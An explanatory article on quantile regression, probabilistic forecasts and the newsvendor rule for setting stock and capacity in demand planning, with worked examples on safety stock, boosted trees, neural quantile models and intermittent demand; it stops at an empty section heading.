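# Quantile regression and probabilistic forecast ensembles for demand planning

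## Why stock and capacity decisions need quantiles

Demand planning means estimating how much of each product customers will want and using that estimate to set purchase orders, production runs and staffing. Shops, factories and repair depots must make these decisions before they know the demand. Ordering too little loses sales or keeps customers waiting, while ordering too much leads to storage costs, markdowns or waste. The right amount to order depends on expected demand, how far actual demand may differ from it, and the costs of ordering too much or too little.

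A probabilistic forecast gives a probability to every possible level of demand. Quantile regression produces such forecasts by fitting a model that directly estimates quantiles, such as the level that demand exceeds one time in ten. An ensemble combines the forecasts of several models into one. Planners can use both methods to make stock and capacity decisions through the newsvendor rule, a result from inventory theory.

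### Series, horizons and distributions

Planners work from series, each of which records one quantity at regular intervals, such as the cartons of one yoghurt that one shop sold each day. Sales are an imperfect measure of demand because they stop when the shelf is empty. A retailer may need daily forecasts of more than 20,000 items for hundreds or thousands of stores, according to *Choice under uncertainty*, a chapter of Kolassa, Rostami-Tabar and Siemsen's textbook on demand forecasting. Items add up to brands, brands to categories and categories to a total, which planners call the product hierarchy. Stores likewise add up to distribution centres and chains, and days to weeks. Retailers need daily forecasts to refill stores and weekly ones to run distribution centres (Petropoulos, Apiletti and colleagues, 2020, *Forecasting*, a survey of the field).

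A forecast's horizon is how many periods ahead it predicts. The lead time, which is the time between placing an order and receiving it, determines which horizons matter. Fernández-Palacios, Ceballos and Muñoz-Ocaña (2026), in *Safety stock calculation with heteroscedastic, autocorrelated and non-normal forecast errors*, studied a consumer-goods company that freezes its production plan for four weeks. The company's decision today cannot change next week's stock, so the researchers judged the forecasts by their errors over the fourth to seventh week after the decision.

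A point forecast is a single number, usually the mean of what might happen. A predictive distribution gives a probability to every possible level of future demand. Its usual mathematical form is the cumulative distribution function F, which for any level x is the probability that demand D turns out no higher than x:

F(x) = P(D ≤ x).

Quantiles invert this function. The quantile at level τ (tau, a number between 0 and 1) is the smallest x for which F(x) is at least τ. Demand exceeds the 0.9 quantile one time in ten. If the forecast is a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 20, the 0.025 quantile is 460.8 and the 0.975 quantile is 539.2, so demand should fall between them 95% of the time.

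### The newsvendor rule

The quantile a planner should stock to can be calculated exactly when the seller orders a product once and cannot carry it over. This is called the newsvendor problem, after a newspaper seller who must decide how many copies to stock before the first customer arrives. Let cu be the unit shortage cost, which the seller bears for each unit that customers wanted and did not get, and co the unit surplus cost, which the seller bears for each unit left over.

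Suppose the seller has settled on Q units and considers one more. If demand turns out to be Q or less, the extra unit stays unsold and costs co; the probability of this is F(Q). If demand exceeds Q, the extra unit meets a demand that would have gone unserved and saves cu; the probability of that is 1 − F(Q). The expected change in cost is therefore

co × F(Q) − cu × (1 − F(Q)) = (cu + co) × F(Q) − cu.

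As long as this is negative, the extra unit pays for itself. F(Q) never falls as Q grows, so once the change has stopped being negative it cannot become negative again, and the seller should stop at the first Q for which

F(Q) ≥ cu / (cu + co).

By the definition above, that Q is the quantile at level cu/(cu + co), the critical ratio, often called the critical fractile. Rossi, Prestwich and colleagues (2012), in *Confidence-based Optimization for the Newsvendor Problem*, state the rule in this form for demand in whole units. When demand can take any value and F has no jumps, the inequality becomes an equality.

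Maximising expected profit gives the same answer. Garza Ramírez (2021) shows in *Neural Multi-Quantile Forecasting for Optimal Inventory Management* that expected profit peaks at the quantile level (p − v + B)/(p − g + B), where p is the selling price, v the purchase cost, g the salvage value of each leftover unit and B the penalty for each customer turned away. The numerator is the shortage cost per unit, which is the lost margin plus the penalty, and the surplus cost per unit is v − g. Rescaling these two costs to add up to one turns the total cost of a shortage or surplus into the pinball loss, the error measure that quantile regression minimises.

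*Choice under uncertainty* describes a baker who makes bagels for 10 cents, sells them for $1.50 and gives the leftovers away. The shortage cost is $1.40 per bagel and the surplus cost is $0.10, so the critical ratio is about 0.93. If demand is normal with a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 80, the baker should make about 618. Baking the mean of 500 would meet all demand on only half of days.

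Most products carry over from one period to the next. The newsvendor rule applies to them through the order-up-to policy, under which the planner checks stock at fixed intervals and orders enough to bring it up to a set level. Once the interval is fixed, choosing that level reduces to a newsvendor problem, as Goltsos, Syntetos and colleagues (2022) explain in *Inventory – forecasting*, a review of research that joins the two subjects. The surplus cost is then the cost of holding a unit until the next order, and the relevant demand is everything customers ask for before the next chance to restock. The order-up-to policy is also the most common in the research they reviewed, with 113 articles against 29 for the next policy.

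### A product that sells one or two a week

Suppose weekly demand for a slow-moving item is 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 units with probabilities 0.35, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05, which gives a mean of 1.2. If each unit short costs 9 and each unit left over costs 1, the critical ratio is 0.9.

| Stock | Probability that demand is no higher | Expected units short | Expected units left over | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
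| 0 | 0.35 | 1.20 | 0 | 10.80 |
| 1 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 5.30 |
| 2 | 0.85 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 2.80 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 1.85 | 2.30 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0 | 2.80 | 2.80 |

The 0.9 quantile is 3, the first level at which the cumulative probability reaches 0.9, and 3 is also the cheapest stock. The formula for one more unit matches the table: going from 2 to 3 changes the cost by 10 × 0.85 − 9 = −0.50, and going from 3 to 4 changes it by 10 × 0.95 − 9 = +0.50. A planner who stocked the mean, rounded to 1, would pay 5.30, more than twice the minimum.

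Stocking 2 covers demand in 85% of weeks and stocking 3 covers it in 95%, so no whole number covers exactly 90%. With small counts, a correct 0.9 quantile will usually cover more than 90% of outcomes, and the excess doesn't mean the forecast is bad.

Because the best stock level changes in jumps, an error in the cost estimate can leave it unchanged. Three units remain the cheapest choice for any critical ratio between 0.85 and 0.95, which with a surplus cost of 1 means any shortage cost between about 5.7 and 19. This tolerance is useful because shortage costs are hard to estimate. Kolassa and his co-authors cite research on a mail-order business in which the indirect costs of a stockout, from lost cross-sales and customers who bought less afterwards, came to almost twice the revenue lost on the missing item. For a fast seller, whose distribution has no such jumps, even a small error in the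 cost estimate changes the best stock level.

### Capacity buffers

The same reasoning applies to the number of staff on a shift or hours on a production line. Here the surplus is unused capacity, and the shortage is work left undone for lack of capacity. The capacity buffer is the difference between expected demand and the demand quantile at the critical ratio.

Suppose a planned hour of work costs 20 whether or not it is used. If each missing hour loses an order that would have earned 180 after wages, the critical ratio is 180/(180 + 20) = 0.9, and the planner should hold a large buffer. If overtime at 32 an hour can instead cover any shortfall, each missing hour costs only the extra 12, and the ratio is 12/(12 + 20) = 0.375. The cheapest plan is then below median demand, so the firm should plan to run short more often than not and pay for overtime. For a symmetric distribution, this means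 a negative buffer. Unused hours also can't be carried over to the next day, so capacity often fits the single-period model better than stock does.

### Cycle service level and fill rate

Many firms set a service target so they don't have to estimate the cost of a stockout, as Trapero, Cardós and Kourentzes (2018) point out in *Empirical safety stock estimation based on kernel and GARCH models*. The target still implies a cost. A planner who aims to avoid a stockout 95% of the time is acting as if a missing unit cost 19 times as much as a surplus one, and at a target of 99.99% the multiple is 9,999.

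"Service level" has two common meanings. The cycle service level is the probability of getting from one delivery to the next without running out. It equals F at the chosen stock level, so a cycle service target is a quantile level. The fill rate is the share of units demanded that the firm supplies from stock on time. *Validation of Inventory models for Single-echelon Supply Chain using Discrete-event Simulation* (2018) gives both measures for one set of data. Of 28 cycles, 24 passed without a stockout, a cycle service level of 86%. Customers asked for 16,990 units and the stock fell short by 520, a fill rate of 97%. The cycle service level counts a cycle that ends one unit short as a complete failure, while the fill rate counts only the one missing unit.

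The fill rate is the more widely used of the two in industry, according to *Extensions to the Guaranteed Service Model for Industrial Applications* (2023). It is also harder to plan for, because the planner has to know how large the shortages will be when they happen, and that depends on the whole distribution above the stock level. Stocking to the 0.95 quantile therefore generally does not give a 95% fill rate.

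The fill rate is usually higher than the cycle service level, but it can be lower for slow sellers. With two units in stock, the product in the table avoids a stockout in 85% of weeks but serves only 83% of demand (1.0 of the 1.2 units customers want in an average week). Customers want nothing in 35% of weeks, and those weeks all count as successes in the cycle service level.

### The older recipe

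Long before planners had models for whole distributions they had a formula, and most still use some version of it:

stock = point forecast + z × σ.

Here σ is the standard deviation of past forecast errors and z is the safety factor, the quantile of a standard normal distribution at the target level, which is 1.28 for 0.90, 1.64 for 0.95 and 2.33 for 0.99. The second term is the safety stock. For a lead time of L periods, the textbook version multiplies the safety stock by √L, which is correct only if the errors of successive periods are independent and have the same variance. The most common procedure in the studies that Goltsos and colleagues reviewed was of this kind, combining a simple forecast of the mean, an estimate of the variance and an assumed distribution of errors.

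The recipe is itself a quantile forecast, the quantile of a normal distribution centred on the point forecast. It needs two numbers per product and fits in a spreadsheet cell. It gives the right quantile if errors are normally distributed around zero with constant spread. This means that errors must be equally likely and equally large in both directions, uncertainty must be the same in promotion weeks as in quiet ones, and demand must be able to take any value, including fractions.

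Slow sellers violate both the first and last of these conditions. The product in the table has a standard deviation of 1.17, and a normal curve with its mean and spread puts 15% of the probability below zero. At the 0.9 level the recipe gives 2.69, which rounds to the correct 3 only by luck. With a shortage cost of 4, the critical ratio is 0.8 and the recipe gives 2.18. Rounding up means stocking 3 units at an expected cost of 2.05, when 2 units would cost 1.80. Rounding to the nearest whole number gives the right answer here but fails when the shortage cost is 39. The recipe then gives 3.49, and stocking 3 units has an expected cost of 3.80, compared with 2.80 for 4 units.

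For faster-moving goods, the classical formula has different problems. Fernández-Palacios and colleagues tested its conditions on 153 products of their consumer-goods company, which used the formula. Forecast errors in successive weeks were strongly and positively correlated for 50.3% of the products. For 47.1%, the spread of the errors over the four-week decision period depended on how much the company expected to sell. A standard test rejected the normal distribution for 30.7%. Skew was less common, with moderately or highly skewed errors for only 8.5% of the products, and a normal curve was the best fit of three candidate shapes for 45.1%. The formula probably suits the original 218 products less well than these figures suggest, because the researchers excluded 65 that had too little history, heavily biased forecasts, or so long an upper tail that the calculated safety stock exceeded a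 month of sales.

The company had already tried to avoid assuming a constant spread by setting each safety stock as a number of days of forecast demand, so that the buffer grew and shrank with the forecast. But this assumes that uncertainty is exactly proportional to volume for every product, which the tests did not support either. The spread also changes over the years. In *Beyond recency and magnitude* (2026), Fernández-Palacios, Ceballos and Muñoz-Ocaña found that one year of errors was too short to measure the risk at high service levels, and that pooling several years was misleading because the distribution of the errors had changed over that time.

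Trapero and colleagues replace z × σ with the empirical quantile of past lead-time forecast errors at the target service level. This requires no assumption about the shape of the error distribution, such as normality, but estimating high quantiles takes many observations. Of twenty past errors, only one is expected to lie above the 0.95 quantile.

With little data, a stock decision can be wrong even when the type of demand distribution is known. Rossi and colleagues simulated a newsvendor with 50 potential customers a day, each of whom buys with probability 0.5, a shortage cost of 3 and a surplus cost of 1. The stock level with the lowest expected cost is 27. Given ten days of demand and the correct type of distribution, two standard estimation methods both gave 29, and the 90% confidence interval for the optimal stock ran from 27 to 31. A single product's history rarely holds enough observations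 to estimate a high quantile reliably, let alone separate ones for promotions, holidays and ordinary weeks.

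## How quantile regression learns a quantile

Quantile regression treats a quantile as the solution to a minimisation problem, so a model can estimate it from price, season, recent sales and, optionally, the histories of thousands of other products.

### The pinball loss

Least-squares regression estimates the mean because the mean has the smallest expected squared error. The pinball loss does the same job for quantiles. If the forecast is q and demand turns out to be y, the loss at level τ is

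τ × (y − q) when y is above q, and (1 − τ) × (q − y) when y is below it.

At τ = 0.9, a forecast of 10 units has a loss of 2.7 if demand is 13 and 0.3 if demand is 7, so a unit of under-forecasting counts nine times as much as a unit of over-forecasting. At τ = 0.5, both count equally and the loss is half the absolute error, which the median minimises. Tyralis and Papacharalampous (2024), in *A review of predictive uncertainty estimation with machine learning*, note that quantile forecasts at many closely spaced levels together estimate the whole predictive distribution.

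Koenker (2017), in *Quantile regression 40 years on*, proves that the quantile minimises the expected loss by differentiating it. Suppose the forecast rises by a tiny amount. If demand is above q, which happens with probability 1 − F(q), the loss falls at the rate τ. If demand is below q, which happens with probability F(q), the loss rises at the rate 1 − τ. The derivative of the expected loss is therefore

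(1 − τ) × F(q) − τ × (1 − F(q)) = F(q) − τ.

The derivative of the expected pinball loss with respect to the forecast q is F(q) − τ, where F is the cumulative distribution function of demand. It is negative when F(q) is below τ and positive when F(q) is above τ, so the expected loss is lowest where F reaches τ, which is the τ quantile.

The derivative is also the newsvendor's cost of one more unit, divided by cu + co. The costs themselves match in the same way. With τ set to the critical ratio, cu equals (cu + co) × τ and co equals (cu + co) × (1 − τ), so

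newsvendor cost = (cu + co) × pinball loss at the critical ratio.

For the slow seller with costs of 9 and 1, the expected pinball loss at 0.9 is a tenth of the expected cost. The loss is 0.53 for a stock of one unit, 0.23 for three and 0.28 for four. A model trained at the critical ratio therefore minimises the planner's cost on past data.

In practice, quantile regression minimizes the average loss over past observations instead of the expected loss. Suppose a product sold 3, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 11, 12, 15 and 24 units in ten weeks. At τ = 0.9, the total loss is 14.0 for any forecast from 15 to 24, because each extra unit adds 0.1 in each of nine weeks and subtracts 0.9 in the week with 24 sales. The 0.9 quantile is the smallest of these tied values, 15. If the best week had brought 240 orders instead of 24, the quantile would still be 15, because it depends on how many observations lie above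 it, not how far above it they lie. This protects the forecast against freak orders, but it also means that a forecaster cannot use these ten weeks of data to choose between 15 and 24.

### Linear quantile regression

Sorting past demand is enough to find a quantile if nothing else affects demand. With explanatory variables, which forecasters call features, hardly any two weeks are alike and there is nothing to sort. Minimisation still works. Bassett and Koenker (1978), in *Regression Quantiles*, replaced the single number q with a linear function of the features:

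quantile at level τ = b0 + b1 × x1 + … + bk × xk.

Each quantile level has its own coefficients, chosen to minimise the total pinball loss over the data. Suppose the only feature x is last week's sales, and the fit gives a median of 10 + 0.8x and a 0.9 quantile of 4 + 1.3x. After a week of 40 units, the two forecasts are 42 and 56. After a week of 100 units, they are 90 and 134. The gap between them widens from 14 to 44 units, and a safety stock calculated with a constant σ can't account for this change in spread.

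Fitting the line is a linear programme, meaning that both the quantity to minimise and the constraints are linear. For each past week i, let s be the shortfall of the forecast and r its excess, both at least zero. The task is to choose the coefficients, the s values and the r values that minimise

the sum over all weeks of τ × s + (1 − τ) × r,

subject to forecast + s − r = actual demand in every week. A solution never has s and r both positive in the same week, because reducing both by the same amount would keep the constraint satisfied and lower the total. SAS publishes a short routine that fits the model in this way. According to Koenker, the history of fitting lines by absolute errors goes back to Boscovich and Laplace in the eighteenth century, and economists recognised it as a linear programme in the 1950s. He knew of nobody who had considered levels other than the median before he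 and Bassett began work in the mid-1970s.

The fitted line for quantile τ has almost exactly a fraction τ of the data below it. If the model has p coefficients, including an intercept, and N of n observations lie strictly below the line, then τ normally lies between N/n and (N + p)/n. With 1,000 weeks, five coefficients and τ = 0.9, between 895 and 900 weeks lie below the line. This holds for the data used in the fit even if the true relationship isn't linear, so it is not evidence that 90% of new observations will fall below the line.

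### Boosted trees

A decision tree divides past observations into groups, or leaves, by a series of yes-or-no questions about their features, and gives one forecast for each leaf. Gradient boosting adds up hundreds of small trees, each correcting the sum of those before it. To build the next tree, the algorithm calculates, for each observation, the gradient of the loss, the rate at which the loss changes as the forecast rises.

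The gradient of the pinball loss is −τ for every observation above the forecast and 1 − τ for the rest (Yao and Franklin, 2026, *Convolution Smoothed Quantile Regression for XGBoost*). An observation two units above the forecast has the same gradient as one 2,000 units above, so the gradient gives the direction of the error but not its size. XGBoost, a widely used boosting library, also uses the second derivative of the loss to choose splits and leaf values. For the pinball loss, the second derivative is zero except at the kink, where it doesn't exist. *Composite Quantile Regression With XGBoost Using the Novel Arctan Pinball Loss* (2024) aims to solve this problem. XGBoost's own quantile option replaces the second derivative with a constant, 1 per observation by default.

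A leaf might contain ten weeks whose demand differed from the current 0.9 forecast by −30, −20, −10, 5, 10, 20, 40, 60, 90 and 150 cartons. Seven weeks have a gradient of −0.9 and three have a gradient of 0.1. With a second derivative of 1, the leaf's correction is the negative of the average gradient, which is 0.6 cartons. The correction could never exceed 0.9 cartons, however large the errors, but the 0.9 quantile of the ten errors is 90 cartons.

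The usual remedy is to use the gradient only to form the leaves, then reset each leaf's value to the τ quantile of the errors inside it. The algorithm adds a fraction of that value, such as a tenth, to the forecast and builds the next tree. The scikit-learn library does this whenever a loss is not differentiable, according to the copy of its source code on GitVerse. A comment in that copy identifies the reset with the line search in Jerome Friedman's description of gradient boosting, which finds the best size for each correction once its direction is known. The LightGBM library also refits its leaves. *Multivariate Boosted Trees and Applications to Forecasting and Control* (2020) builds on this with a smoothed loss whose minimum in each leaf is the empirical quantile of the observations there.

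*Parallel gradient boosting for flexible estimation of conditional distributions* (2026), which tests its method on several quantiles at once, suggests that a few hundred observations could be enough for the line search. This saves time but is a bad trade-off at high quantile levels, because only three of 300 observations lie above the 0.99 quantile.

Other researchers have rounded off the kink to give the loss a useful second derivative. One version replaces the kink with a short parabola, so the second derivative is non-zero only within a narrow band. The arctan loss in the 2024 paper has a non-zero second derivative everywhere. Yao and Franklin blur the loss with a small bell curve of width h, so that an observation close to the forecast counts as partly above and partly below it. Their loss stays convex, so it has no false minima where the fitting could get stuck. An earlier smoothing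 method lost this property. With all these methods, heavy smoothing biases the quantile and light smoothing brings back the original problem. Yao and Franklin report accurate and well-calibrated forecasts on simulated data and on air pollution in northern California. They did not test demand data, where zeros and small counts may matter more than the shape of the kink.

### Forests and the level set forecaster

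Quantile regression forests, which Nicolai Meinshausen introduced in 2006, estimate quantiles without pinball loss. An ordinary random forest grows many trees, each on a random sample of the data, and forecasts the average of the leaf means. A quantile regression forest keeps every past demand in each leaf instead of only the mean. To forecast a new week, it finds the leaf where that week falls in each tree, computes the share of past demands in the leaf that were no higher than x, and averages these shares over the trees. This gives an estimate of F(x) for every x, from which the planner can read any quantile.

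A single fitted forest can therefore forecast every quantile level. But the trees split the data to separate high mean demand from low, so they may miss a feature that changes only the spread of demand. A forest also can't forecast a quantile above the highest demand in its training data.

In *Probabilistic Forecasting*, Hasson, Wang and colleagues apply the same idea to any point forecasting model. Their level set forecaster first trains the point model, for example XGBoost, and uses it to forecast every row of the training data. It then sorts the rows by forecast and merges neighbouring rows into bins until each bin has a minimum number of rows. For a new week with a point forecast of 41.7, it finds the bin whose forecasts are closest to 41.7, perhaps those from 40 to 43, and uses the actual demands of those rows as the predictive distribution.

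Hasson and colleagues prove that the estimated probabilities converge to the true ones as data accumulate, provided each bin holds at least (ln n)² of the n rows, or about 133 out of 100,000. The proof assumes that weeks with similar expected demand have similar distributions, which is the main weakness for a retailer. A staple that sells about 40 units every week and a fashion item that sells anything from 0 to 200 can both have a point forecast of 40, and they then share a bin and get the same safety stock. The method also measures spread on the point model's training data, so an overfitted model will probably make the distributions too narrow. The researchers found that the method rivals the best deep learning models in accuracy when it uses tree-based point models.

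### Neural networks with many outputs

A neural network can produce several quantiles by having one output for each. *A Multi-Horizon Quantile Recurrent Forecaster* (Wen, Torkkola and colleagues, 2017) describes MQ-RNN, a network of this kind built at Amazon. It has an output for every combination of horizon and quantile level, so a forecast of twelve weeks at five levels has sixty outputs. The training loss sums the pinball losses of all the outputs over every date in the history from which the network could have made a forecast. Planners can give some levels or horizons more weight than others.

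MQ-RNN uses a recurrent network, which processes the series one period at a time, to condense the history into a list of numbers. Two smaller networks then turn that summary into forecasts. The first combines it with everything known about the future, such as holidays and planned promotions, and produces a separate summary for each horizon. The second takes the summary for one horizon and that week's events, and outputs all the quantiles for the week. This lets the forecast rise sharply in exactly the week of a promotion.

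Earlier methods cut each series at random dates and treated each piece as a separate training example. Wen and colleagues instead attached the forecasting part of the network at every date, so that one pass over a series trains it on the forecasts from all those dates. They report that this greatly improved accuracy and made training more stable. They also tried replacing the recurrent network with a convolutional one, which applies filters across the whole history. Later designs, such as the Temporal Fusion Transformer of 2021, kept the fixed set of quantile levels.

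MQ-RNN is a global model, trained on many series together. The forecast for a product with three months of history can benefit from the launches and promotions of other products, and the rare high-demand weeks of thousands of products add up to a sizeable sample. But the pinball loss is in units of product, so without rescaling, bestsellers dominate the training. *Stabilizing distribution-free probabilistic forecasts* (Van Belle, Wen and colleagues, 2026) divides each series' loss by its average period-to-period change so that all series count equally.

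A network trained at 0.5, 0.9 and 0.95 has no output for 0.93, which is a nuisance if the cost of a shortage changes. The planner must interpolate or retrain. Van Belle and colleagues avoid this by having the network output the whole quantile function as a chain of straight lines, a method that Gasthaus and colleagues introduced in 2019. The function at level α is

q(α) = γ + Σ (βl − βl−1) × max(α − dl, 0),

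where γ is the starting value, the d's are the levels at which the slope changes, the β's are the slopes and β0 is zero. Suppose γ is 2 and the slope is 10 from level 0, 20 from level 0.5 and 100 from level 0.9. The median is then 2 + 0.5 × 10 = 7, the 0.9 quantile is 7 + 0.4 × 20 = 15, and the 0.95 quantile is 15 + 0.05 × 100 = 20. The function ends at 25 when α reaches 1, so this forecast rules out any demand above 25.

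Training sums the pinball loss over a fine grid of quantile levels. Gasthaus and colleagues learned the points where the quantile function's slope changes during training, but Van Belle and colleagues found that this made training harder and fixed those points in advance. Because they had the whole quantile function, they could also penalise large changes between successive forecasts for the same week, which made the forecasts steadier without a substantial loss of quality.

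An implicit quantile network takes the quantile level as an input. During training, the algorithm draws a random level for each example and applies the pinball loss at that level. The planner can then get a forecast for any level, such as 0.93, although levels close to 1 rarely come up in training.

### Pretrained models

Pretrained time-series models extend the global approach to products that were not in the training data. The developer trains one large network on many series from different fields. The planner then supplies a product's recent history and gets a forecast without further training.

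The models produce quantiles in different ways. Amazon's Chronos (2024) rescales a series, sorts its values into 4,096 bins and predicts the probability of each bin for the next value, much as a language model does for the next word. Chronos samples from these probabilities repeatedly to simulate futures, then ranks them to get the quantiles. With 20 simulated futures, the 0.99 quantile is the highest simulated value. Chronos-Bolt, a faster version from the same year, is trained with the pinball loss to output the nine quantiles from 0.1 to 0.9 directly. Google's TimesFM outputs the mean and the same nine quantiles. Neither outputs the 0.97 or 0.99 quantile that a grocer may need, and extrapolating from 0.9 requires an assumption about the shape of the tail. Chronos-2 (2025) outputs 21 quantiles from 0.01 to 0.99 and, unlike the original Chronos, accepts information about the future, such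 as planned prices.

### When quantiles cross

A model can easily forecast a 0.9 quantile below the median, which is impossible in a real distribution. In the linear example above, the median was 10 + 0.8x and the 0.9 quantile was 4 + 1.3x, so the lines cross at x = 12. After a week with sales of 5 units, the median forecast is 14 and the 0.9 quantile is 10.5. Any two straight lines with different slopes cross somewhere, and Koenker concludes that such a model is at best a local approximation. Boosted trees have the same problem if each quantile level has its own set of trees, because nothing links the sets. Yao and Franklin note that crossing is most common for feature values unlike those in the training data, such as a deeper discount than the shop has offered before.

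The simplest fix is to sort the forecasts, so that the lower number becomes the median and the higher one the 0.9 quantile. If the forecasts for levels τ1 < τ2 are in the wrong order by a gap g, sorting them reduces their combined pinball loss by exactly (τ2 − τ1) × g, whatever demand turns out to be. Here the reduction is 0.4 × 3.5 = 1.4. If demand is 12, for example, the combined loss falls from 2.35 to 0.95. Sorting makes the forecasts consistent, but they may still be inaccurate. A crossing is a useful sign that the model has little data for weeks of that kind.

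Training all quantile levels together makes crossing rarer. XGBoost can grow trees whose leaves hold one quantile for each level, so all levels share the same groups of observations. The quantiles of one group are always in order, so they cannot cross in the first tree. Later trees fit errors that differ between levels, so crossing becomes possible. Yao and Franklin found crossing rates close to zero with these trees. Neural networks such as MQ-RNN share most of their parameters between levels, but their quantiles can still cross.

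A network can prevent crossing by outputting the lowest quantile and then increments that can't be negative. If the 0.5 quantile is 7 and the next increments are 8 and 5, the quantiles at 0.9 and 0.95 are 15 and 20. Park and colleagues proposed such a design in 2022. The straight-line functions of Van Belle and colleagues also prevent crossing because their slopes are never negative. Quantiles from forests and the level set forecaster can't cross because they all come from a single distribution.

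### Few observations in the far tail

About five of 1,000 observations lie above the 0.995 quantile. If the observations are independent and the 995th smallest is used as the estimate, the true probability that demand exceeds it will be between 0.26% and 1.05% in nine out of ten samples. A planner who stocks to this estimate, aiming to run out once in 200 periods, may therefore run out anywhere from once in 380 periods to once in 95.

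Conditioning on features leaves even fewer observations for estimating an extreme quantile. If 50 of the 1,000 days had a promotion, the 0.995 quantile for promotion days must be estimated from those 50 observations, and the expected number above it is only 0.25. The same problem occurs in each leaf of a boosted tree. In a leaf of 100 observations, resetting the value to the 0.995 quantile sets it to the maximum. Larger leaves help, but they may mix weeks that differ in important ways. Training on many products adds extreme observations, which helps if the products have similar tails.

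Conformal adjustment, which shifts quantiles to match recent coverage, has the same problem because it also estimates a high quantile from a limited number of past errors.

### Assuming a shape

The alternative is to assume a family of distributions and estimate its parameters, so that every observation, including those near the middle, helps to locate the tail. If demand is normal, estimating the 0.9 quantile by ranking observations takes about 1.6 times as many observations as estimating it just as precisely from the mean and standard deviation. At the 0.995 quantile, ranking takes about 5.5 times as many.

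The assumed shape may be wrong, and more data won't correct the error. Suppose demand has an exponential distribution, which has a long upper tail, with a mean and standard deviation of 100 units. A normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation has a 0.995 quantile of 358 units, but the true value is 530. Demand exceeds 358 units in 2.8% of periods instead of 0.5%.

Forecasters often model counts with the negative binomial distribution, which allows the variance to exceed the mean. Amazon's DeepAR neural network outputs the parameters of a negative binomial for each period. According to Wen and colleagues, the network is trained to make the observed demands as likely as possible under those parameters, and it forecasts by simulating future demand.

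A distribution family can also have more than one version. *Distributional regression for demand forecasting in e-grocery* (Ulrich, Jahnke and colleagues, 2018) uses two versions of the negative binomial, with variances μ + σμ² and μ + σμ, where μ is the mean and σ is a parameter estimated from the data. With σ = 0.5 and a mean of 40, the standard deviation is 29 in the first version and 8 in the second.

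Their study uses GAMLSS (generalised additive models for location, scale and shape). GAMLSS can give each parameter of the distribution its own equation, so price or weekday can change the spread and skew of demand, whereas in an ordinary regression they can change only the mean. In the simplest case, demand is normally distributed, and its mean and the logarithm of its standard deviation are separate smooth curves in the same feature.

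Ulrich and colleagues compared this approach with quantile regression at a German retailer that delivers groceries ordered online. The retailer aims for service levels of 97% to 99%, because a customer who can't get one item may abandon the whole basket. They forecast daily demand at six fulfilment centres for tomatoes, carrots, grapes, mushrooms and minced meat, none of which the retailer keeps for a second day. They trained each model on twelve months of data, forecast the next month, moved forward a month and repeated this for a year. The features included price, recent demand and orders already placed, since customers can book up to fourteen days ahead. The website recorded what customers wanted before showing them what was out of stock, so stockouts did not distort the data.

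At a target of 97%, a surplus cost of €1 per unit implies a shortage cost of about €32 per unit, so ranking the models by total cost is the same as ranking them by pinball loss at 0.97. For each of the five products, a GAMLSS model had the lowest cost, up to 25% below that of ordinary linear regression. Quantile regression and quantile regression forests also did well. Random forests that combined a point forecast with an assumed distribution and a constant spread did much worse, which suggests that letting the spread vary mattered a lot.

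These results favour GAMLSS less clearly than they seem to. The best of the five distributions tested differed between products, and the researchers identified it from the same year of forecasts that they used for the comparison. A planner has to choose a distribution beforehand, and the wrong choice can be expensive. For grapes, GAMLSS with a Poisson distribution, which forces the variance to equal the mean, was among the models that missed the service target by up to 17%. GAMLSS also used smooth curves for its features, while the quantile regression appears to have been linear.

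The two distribution-free methods came closer to the target service level for grapes, and only the quantile regression forest exceeded 97%. A method can have better coverage but higher costs because coverage depends only on how often demand exceeds the stock. A forecast that sets stock too high on quiet days and too low on Mondays, when this retailer's business customers order, can reach 97% overall and still cost more than one that matches stock to each day's demand.

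## Small counts, zeros and stockouts

Quantile regression works best when demand can take any value and the records show everything customers wanted. Slow-moving products sell in small whole numbers with many zeros, and when a product sells out, its recorded sales are lower than demand. Both problems distort the high quantiles that planners use to set stock.

### Intermittent demand

Demand is intermittent when periods with sales are mixed with periods without. Spare parts are the standard example, and Petropoulos and colleagues note that intermittent items dominate the stock of after-sales businesses. Forecasters describe such a series with two numbers. The average demand interval is the number of periods divided by the number with demand, so a part that customers ordered in 8 of 84 months has an interval of 10.5. The squared coefficient of variation measures how much order sizes vary, and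 is the variance of the non-zero demands divided by their squared mean. Forecasters commonly classify a series as intermittent if its interval is above 1.32 and its squared coefficient of variation is below 0.49, and as lumpy if both numbers are above those thresholds.

Suppose a product sells nothing on 60% of days, and 1, 2, 3 or 4 units with probabilities 0.20, 0.10, 0.06 and 0.04. Every quantile up to level 0.6 is then zero. The median forecast of zero is correct and has the smallest expected absolute error, 0.74 units against 0.94 for a forecast of one. But a shop that stocked to the median would never sell anything. Stocking nothing is cheapest only if a missing unit costs no more than 1.5 times as much as a surplus one, which puts the critical ratio at 0.6 or below.

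*fable.intermittent* (Damato, Zambon and colleagues, 2026) compares eleven forecasting methods on four sets of intermittent series. One set covers 5,000 Royal Air Force spare parts, with no demand in 90% of months. On that set, seven methods had the same scaled pinball loss at the median, 0.316, presumably because they nearly always forecast zero. Two methods that assume a normal distribution scored 0.536 and 0.549, although one of them was among the best at forecasting the mean. A normal distribution's median equals its mean, so it cannot have a positive mean and a median of zero.

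### Coverage and rounding

The correct quantile of a count usually covers demand more often than its stated level, sometimes by a wide margin, as the weekly example in the first section showed. For this product, stocks of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 units cover demand on 60%, 80%, 90%, 96% and 100% of days, so the correct 0.65 quantile is 1 unit, which covers demand on 80% of days.

Most quantile regression models output fractions, but a shop can't stock 2.2 units. The slope of the expected pinball loss is F(q) − τ, which for a count is constant between one whole number and the next. The loss is therefore lowest at a whole number, and a fractional forecast should go up if the slope there is negative and down if it is positive. For the example product at τ = 0.95, the slope between 2 and 3 is 0.90 − 0.95 = −0.05, so a forecast of 2.2 should go up to 3. Between 3 and 4 it is 0.96 − 0.95 = +0.01, so 3.8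 should go down to 3. Rounding to the nearest whole number gets both wrong, and always rounding up gets the second wrong. The right direction depends on F, which a model fitted at a single quantile level does not estimate.

Rounding within a forecasting method can also cause bias. One method that Damato and colleagues tested simulates future demand by redrawing past order sizes, adding random variation and rounding the results to positive whole numbers. They suggest that the rounding makes its quantiles for order size too high.

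### Smoothing the counts

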